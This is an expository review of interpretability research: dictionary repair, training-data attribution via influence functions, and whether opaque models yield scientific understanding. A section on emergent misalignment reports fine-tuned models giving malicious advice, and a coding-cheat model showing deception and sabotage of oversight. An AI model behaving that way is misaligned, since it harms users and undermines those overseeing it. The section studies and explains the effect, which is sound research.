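The proposed repair needs about 2,000 activations from the new text but no labels. It first rotates the dictionary towards the directions that matter in the new text, changing the dictionary as little as possible. It then adjusts each feature's direction so that the features reproduce the new activations more accurately. The rules for when each feature activates stay the same. The procedure took less than three seconds on models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

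To test the repair, Lim and colleagues removed the features that the dictionary marked as most important and measured how much the model's score for its prediction fell. A larger fall suggests that the dictionary had identified features the model uses. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, the repair raised a standardised measure of this fall from 0.737 to 0.963 in GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The rotation alone aligned the GPT-2 dictionary perfectly with the new directions but reduced the measure to 0.44, so good alignment does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

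These tests show that the repaired features have stronger effects on the model, but not that they help forecast its behaviour. Changing a feature's direction may also change its meaning, even if its label stays the same. The repair requires activations from the new text, so a developer cannot make it before the shift begins.

### A competition in forecasting

Most of these studies used small models or simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a public competition with strong mathematical models and olympiad problems. Each entry receives a problem, a model that has solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change.

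One problem, for example, gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. The organisers wrote a short program that calculates the answer for other side lengths, so they can test the model on many versions. They label a solution as not robust if the model fails on most of the changed versions, and leave out unclear cases. They planned to use 180 problems, half of them unpublished, and at least eight models, which would give about 1,200 cases for training and 240 for the final test.

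The organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion weights. A probe that read the model's activations at the end of the problem was right 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69 per cent of the time. The probe's result varied by about 8 points and the classifier's by about 10, so the probe may be no better than guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. The classifier measures the model's confidence and does not explain how the model solves the problem.

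The rules of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge also allow entries that use only a model's outputs, so a winning entry would be evidence for interpretability only if it beat the best method that ignores the internals by more than a few points. With 240 test cases, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, and probably more because the same 30 problems recur across the models. According to the competition's website, entries were due by 25 October 2026 and the workshop is on 11 December.

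## Can training explain what a model does?

Researchers can also ask how a finished network came to behave as it does, without examining its internals. Training produced the behaviour, and in principle the network's designers know all the code, settings and data used in training.

### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network has a short description, and propose understanding it through the recipe that produced it. The recipe consists of the architecture (how the neurons connect), the objective (the error that training reduces), the learning rule (how each step changes the weights) and the data. Everything except the data can be described in a few equations and pages of code.

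They consider this knowledge more useful than the weights. Someone who has only the weights of a photograph classifier can do little except classify photographs, while someone with the recipe can adapt it to a new task. In their view, the weights are hard to summarise because most of their content comes from the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no learning rule contains such facts.

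Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can communicate the training data the way they can communicate the code. Someone could read out the contents and label of every picture, but no listener would grasp the whole. This is a large concession, because the same code can produce a network that recognises cats or one that detects pneumonia, depending on the data.

People can also know a recipe completely and still fail to predict the result. Stein and Raidl give an example from population biology, the rule *x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ). After ten steps, it gives 0.530 from a starting value of 0.51 and 0.996 from a starting value of 0.52. The rule is easy to understand, but hardly anyone could guess these results without working through the steps.

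They argue that training is similar. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio found that changing only the range of the random starting weights could change the test error by about 12 percentage points. Small changes to the data can matter too. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image too slightly for a person inspecting the data to notice, and the retrained model changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. They had designed the alteration to do this, so a random one would rarely matter as much.

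The recipe is still useful for deciding what to test. Colour and softness rose together in the trader's training fruits, so she knows to test a fruit that is soft but green.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Data attribution asks a narrower question: how would a prediction change if one training example were removed or given more weight? Retraining the model without the example would answer it, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning, estimate the answer without retraining. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the formula as

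*f*(θ̂₋ᵢ) − *f*(θ̂) ≈ (1/*N*) **q**ᵀ *H*⁻¹ **g**ᵢ.

Here θ̂ denotes the trained weights, θ̂₋ᵢ the weights that training would have produced without example *i*, and *N* the number of examples. The function *f* is the output of interest, such as the prediction for one fruit. The gradient **g**ᵢ contains the rate at which the loss on example *i* changes with each weight, and **q** is the gradient of *f*. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change.

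Training ends where the loss gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Without example *i*, the weights shift until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. The shift is small if the loss curves sharply, which is why the formula uses the inverse of *H*. Multiplying by **q** converts the shift into a change in the output.

Suppose the trader predicts how many days a fruit needs to ripen by multiplying its hardness by a single weight, θ. She has 25 training fruits, all of hardness 2. Twenty-four took 4 days to ripen and one took 9. Training minimises the average of ½(2θ − days)², which gives θ = 2.1, so she predicts 6.3 days for a new fruit of hardness 3. She can estimate the influence of the slow fruit as follows.

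1. The gradient of its loss is 2 × (2 × 2.1 − 9) = −9.6.
2. The Hessian is 2² = 4.
3. The prediction for the new fruit rises by 3 for each unit of θ, so **q** is 3.
4. The estimated change is (1/25) × 3 × (1/4) × (−9.6) = −0.288 days.

If she retrains without the slow fruit, θ is 2 and the prediction is 6 days, so the true change is −0.3. The formula extends a straight line from the current weights, so it becomes less accurate as the share of data removed grows. With only four fruits, one of them slow, the formula would give −1.4 days when the true change is −1.9.

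*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) explains that deep networks break the formula's assumptions. The formula requires training to have reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley in the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions and be flat in others. Flat directions make *H* impossible to invert. Researchers can adjust *H* to make it invertible, but the result then measures how the trained model responds to a change in an example's weight, which may differ from the effect of retraining without that example. The Hessian also has 10¹⁶ entries for a network with 100 million weights, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC and TRAK.

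### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The standard test of these methods is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data, use the attribution method to predict an output of each retrained model, and correlate the rankings of the predicted and actual outputs. A perfect method scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports a score of 0.46 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, an early language model, when each retraining used half the data.

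Some of the shortfall comes from chance, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed gives a different model. If the seed causes λ times as much variance as the choice of data, and researchers average *R* retrained models for each subset, the correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/*R*). Vary and colleagues put λ at about 3.4 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10. At that value, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with single retrained models and 0.77 with averages of five.

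Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid this noise by studying one particular model. They fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, then calculate the exact derivative of the output by working backwards through every training step. They tested the method by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, and removing a random 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. Their predictions of the effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance. Accuracy fell as they removed more data. Explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The method also works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects, which may require changing the training procedure.

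Random removals show whether a method predicts small changes, but not whether it finds the examples from which a model learned something. Dai and colleagues tested this with 15 grammatical patterns, such as the one that makes "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and "noticed herself" wrong. They trained small language models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrated it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the others and trained again. For every pattern and in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median extra loss of about 12 points. The effect was specific to the pattern, since removing the sentences chosen for it lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points.

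Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the influential examples are the ones a person would expect. They trained models with and without the sentences that contained a construction or mentioned a fact, and kept the test questions that only the full model got right. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential examples contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was 30 per cent, although a simple search for shared words found them every time. For facts, at most 35 per cent mentioned both parts, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds mentioned only one part. Some of these may be genuine influences, since a model can learn a likely answer from how often a name appears, but a user would still be mistaken to read the list as the model's sources.

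In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When a single document taught each fact, TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent, and EK-FAC's figure fell from 70 to 45 per cent. One cause was the usual loss. Its gradient is almost zero for words the trained model already predicts confidently, including the words that state the fact. Using a different loss and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also improved results in a separate test that used retraining.

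Even with a better loss, measuring the influence of each training document separately can fail to explain an answer. If 50 documents teach the same fact, a model trained without any one of them will probably still state it correctly. Each document then has almost no influence by itself, although together they are the whole reason for the answer.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the change.

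In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that had become more active after the harmful training. From 2.1 million features they selected ten with strong effects on malicious behaviour. The strongest was active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters, or personas, from its original training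 text. On their account, strengthening a malicious persona lowers the loss by making bad code or advice more likely, but also brings out that persona's other behaviour.

This account has had some success with new cases. Wang and colleagues found the toxic feature more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model gave no malicious answers in their main test, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests. The feature was also more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, although the main test still showed no misalignment. Malicious answers appeared only when the training mixture contained 25 per cent bad health advice or 75 per cent insecure code. A developer could use the feature as an early warning, though Wang and colleagues selected the feature already knowing what misbehaviour they were looking for.

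A stronger test is to change the supposed cause during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports such a test on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, the researchers identified a small set of persona directions in the model's activations. Removing these directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the personas existed before the harmful training, but it comes from one model.

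Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of such persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). These stories are a plausible source, but confirming that would require training a model without them.

Some researchers suspect instead that the model forgets its safety training. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, which suggests that forgetting is not the main cause. But the persona account has gaps too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some,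 and the persona account leaves it unclear why good answers would strengthen a malicious character.

Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the harmful training. They used the model's activations on each question before that training to predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in its later scores. They fitted this prediction to scores from models that were already misaligned, so a developer could not have used it before the first such training run.

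### How far can anyone follow learning?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI has to explain why behaviours develop during training, and that studying finished models is not enough. An account of training would apply to every model the procedure produces, not just to one set of weights. Their example is neurons that respond to only one class of image. These once seemed a promising way to interpret networks, but later work found that they harm performance and are left over from early training. Li and colleagues suspected much the same of the odd bracket test in their one-layer models.

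Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, intervene when training goes wrong, and design a procedure that reliably gives the property they want. Developers can already predict the overall loss from a model's size and computing budget, using formulas called scaling laws. Researchers are much further from designing such procedures. For instance, nobody knows what share of the training pictures of a profession should show women for an image generator's output to match the real share, and copying the real share doesn't work. Biderman and colleagues add that a formula fitted to past runs, or a procedure found by trial and error, can succeed without explaining anything. On this view, Lillicrap and Kording's recipe is the start of an explanation, and researchers still have to connect the recipe to the model's behaviour.

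Stein and Raidl doubt how far that work can go, because training shares several properties with complex natural systems. Besides sensitivity to starting conditions, they point to feedback between weights. Each weight's next change depends on all the other weights and in turn affects theirs, much as populations of predators and prey limit each other. Researchers have struggled to find a manageable theory of how individual weights change in realistic networks, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. The order of the data also matters. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on new shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it had first trained on simpler ones. Stein and Raidl suspect that trying to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless methods are built to be interpretable from the outset.

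Biderman and colleagues argue against this kind of scepticism that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with highly random processes, and succeed by describing them statistically. Stein and Raidl themselves see coarser descriptions as promising. Lillicrap and Kording had rejected comparing brains to gases, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while brain cells may each be unique and keep traces of a lifetime. Trained weights look more like brain cells in this respect, but researchers can still use scaling laws to predict some properties of networks without following each weight.

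Other properties vary too much from run to run. One example is how well McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 copies of BERT handled sentences with swapped subjects and objects. A theory that treats the random seed as chance could at best give the probability of each result, so someone using one of the copies would still have to test that copy.

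## Does explaining the model explain the world?

The trader may study her network and learn how it sorts fruit. She may also hope to learn how fruit ripens, but studying the network may not teach her this, because a network can sort fruit perfectly using a feature that plays no part in ripening. Scientists who train networks on data about patients or earthquakes often want to learn about the disease or the earthquake. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can learn this from a model that nobody fully understands.

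### The link between model and phenomenon

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that black-box models can help us understand the phenomena they model. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is easy to follow. He placed two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin when more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins ended up in separate clusters. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows how mild preferences could produce a segregated city. A how-actually explanation of a real city also needs evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Studies in the early 1990s provided some limited evidence of this, which could not have come from examining the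 model more closely.

Sullivan then compares two equally opaque image networks. One, published in 2017, classifies skin lesions from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so they can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

The other, which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published in 2018, infers sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that exposure to hormones before birth affects sexual orientation. But the pictures came from dating websites, and the network also relied on grooming and pose, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan adds that much of the other evidence counts against the theory. The network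 predicts well but does not help us understand why people differ in sexual orientation.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that people cannot judge the link between a model and what it models without understanding the model. Sullivan pointed out that a climate scientist doesn't need to know which of several methods a program uses to calculate factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Räz and Beisbart reply that everyone involved knows what a factorial is, but nobody has a comparable description of what an image classifier computes. Until researchers know which features a network uses, they don't know which links to check. For example, researchers had to discover that the pneumonia networks were using signs of the hospital before they could see how weak the link to the disease was. Räz and Beisbart accept that an opaque network can reveal correlations and suggest hypotheses, but they think that explaining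 why something happens requires getting close to the real mechanism.

Sullivan concedes that someone who knows only a model's inputs and outputs can learn little from it. She thinks heatmaps and similar tools supply enough of the missing knowledge, but this looks optimistic given how often they miss shortcuts or raise false alarms. Better tools would not remove the need for a link between the model and the world. A complete account of the orientation network would show exactly how it used jaw shapes and hairstyles, but not whether hormones had influenced either.

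### Two perfect models of a rolling ball

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, generalise this point. Reliability depends only on the phenomenon's outcomes and faithfulness only on the model, so scientists can check both without knowing anything about how the phenomenon works. They conclude that no combination of the two checks can justify a claim about the phenomenon's causes or mechanism, even if the model and the explanation are both perfect.

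Suppose a ball starts from rest on a gentle slope and has rolled 1, 4, 9 and 16 centimetres after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. Two models give these distances. A squaring model squares the time in seconds. A stepping model keeps a stored value, which starts at zero. Every second it adds the stored value plus 1 to the distance, then raises the stored value by 2.

| Seconds | Squaring model | Stepping model | New stored value |
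|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 9 + 6 + 1 = 16 | 8 |

Both models are always right about this slope. The stepping model's stored value equals the ball's speed in centimetres per second, so a physicist who read a faithful explanation of that model and took the value for a real property of the ball would be correct. A physicist with the squaring model would have equally good test results and an equally faithful explanation, but might wrongly conclude that the ball's position depends only on the time since its release. If the slope levels out after 3 seconds, the ball keeps its speed of 6 centimetres per second and has rolled 15 centimetres after 4 seconds, not the 16 that the squaring model predicts. Since the two physicists have the same evidence, Oh and Jin would say that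 the one with the stepping model is right by luck. Somebody has to experiment on the ball to find out which of them is right.

The same problem can arise with models that are far from perfect. Oh and Jin discuss the COVID-19 networks, which may have relied partly on how patients were positioned for their X-rays. Suppose sick and healthy patients are positioned differently in every hospital that researchers can reach. A network that uses only positioning would then pass every test, however many of those hospitals were included. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would expose the network's reliance on positioning, but researchers would have to create that image or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way. Doing either requires knowledge about X-rays and disease that researchers cannot get from the network's test results or from a faithful explanation.

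Designers can also build a known mechanism into a model, so that a faithful explanation of the model describes the phenomenon correctly. Oh and Jin reply that the designers supplied the mechanism themselves, so they need separate evidence for it.

The argument is compatible with using models to find candidate hypotheses, which scientists then compare with existing theory or test by experiment. It also does not show that explanations of models usually mislead people about the world. If training generally led networks to the real mechanism, a faithful explanation of a network would be good evidence about that mechanism. Researchers can investigate whether training does this by using networks trained on a phenomenon they already understand.

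### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planets. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

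Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law by giving it a little training on a new task and examining how it extrapolated. They trained it on the force on the planets at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them did not include distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

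In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each one by its own list of numbers, initially random. The network therefore had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly have calculated gravity.

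Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates directly, using simpler orbits around a star of fixed mass, and varied how many past positions the networks could use. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet moves approximately according to

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration.

A network that sees only two positions needs the acceleration (which is proportional to the force) or something equivalent. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The researchers tested how accurately a linear formula could recover each kind of quantity from the networks' activations.

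| Quantity recovered from the activations | *R*² with 2 positions | *R*² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks that were given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately. A physicist who picked the most accurate network and explained it faithfully would therefore learn about ellipses, and might never think of a force. This is close to a real version of the two ball models, but the evidence is incomplete, because a network may not use every quantity that researchers can recover from its activations.

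Liu and colleagues obtained an internal representation of force without building in the law of gravity, and they present this as a step towards automated discovery. But they chose two positions because Newtonian mechanics requires only two, and they looked for force because they knew it mattered. Scientists studying an unknown law would not have this knowledge, and they would choose the wrong network if they selected by accuracy.

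### Suggesting a hypothesis and justifying it

A model can still lead scientists to a true hypothesis that they justify in another way. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery (how people arrive at an idea) and the context of justification (their reasons for accepting it). He argues that opacity is a problem mainly when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, and that it matters much less when they use the output to decide what to investigate.

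His clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that mathematicians calculate by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Using gradients, they found that three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a relation between it and the signature. They found counterexamples to their first version, revised it and proved that for every knot *K* of a large class called hyperbolic knots,

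|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³.

Here σ is the signature, *c* is a constant, and vol and inj are two other geometric measurements. Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved. Duede adds that the gradients only saved time, because the researchers could have found the important measurements by trying different combinations of inputs.

Earthquakes are a harder case because no proof is available. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. They then found three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts. Accounting for the forecasts does not by itself explain earthquakes, but Duede argues that the revised theory has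 its own support because it predicts aftershocks better than the old one and agrees with established physics.

Opacity can still waste researchers' time in the context of discovery. The mathematicians could easily refute a bad conjecture with a counterexample, but a medical researcher might spend years on a trial of a hypothesis that came from a hospital's X-ray markers. An explanation that exposed the shortcut would be useful before the trial, although it could not replace the trial.

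### Images of black holes

Sometimes an algorithm's output is itself the scientific finding. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes, but its data are so sparse that many images fit them. Algorithms fill the gaps using assumptions, for example that the image is smooth. The astronomers also collect data faster than they can analyse them. They published an image from their 2018 observations only in 2024. Machine learning could speed up the analysis.

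Doboszewski and Elder set out conditions under which astronomers could trust an opaque algorithm for this. Its training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should keep track of any biases it introduces. They should first use the algorithm in areas that other methods have already explored. In a new area, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

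A search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images comes close to this ideal. An algorithm trained on volunteers' classifications found 2,487 possible trails, and scientists who checked them confirmed 1,701. The scientists didn't need to know how the algorithm recognised a trail, because they could look at the images themselves.

PRIMO, a learning algorithm, used the same data as the original image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 to produce one about twice as sharp. It had learned from 30,720 simulated images how fine details correlate with coarse ones, and it used these correlations to add detail that the telescopes could not resolve and that nobody can check directly. Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the simulations than about opacity, because PRIMO's method is not particularly opaque.

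For M87, they consider this a modest worry, because one group of simulations agrees with the observations. PRIMO could also reconstruct simulated black holes after training on random structures, though less efficiently, which suggests that it does not simply reproduce its training images. The worry is greater for Sagittarius A*, the black hole in our galaxy. Astronomers compared simulations of it with 11 observed properties. Six simulations matched all 11 at first, but each failed at least one test when run for longer. The astronomers could not tell whether the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods were at fault, and they could not find out by explaining an algorithm trained on the simulations.
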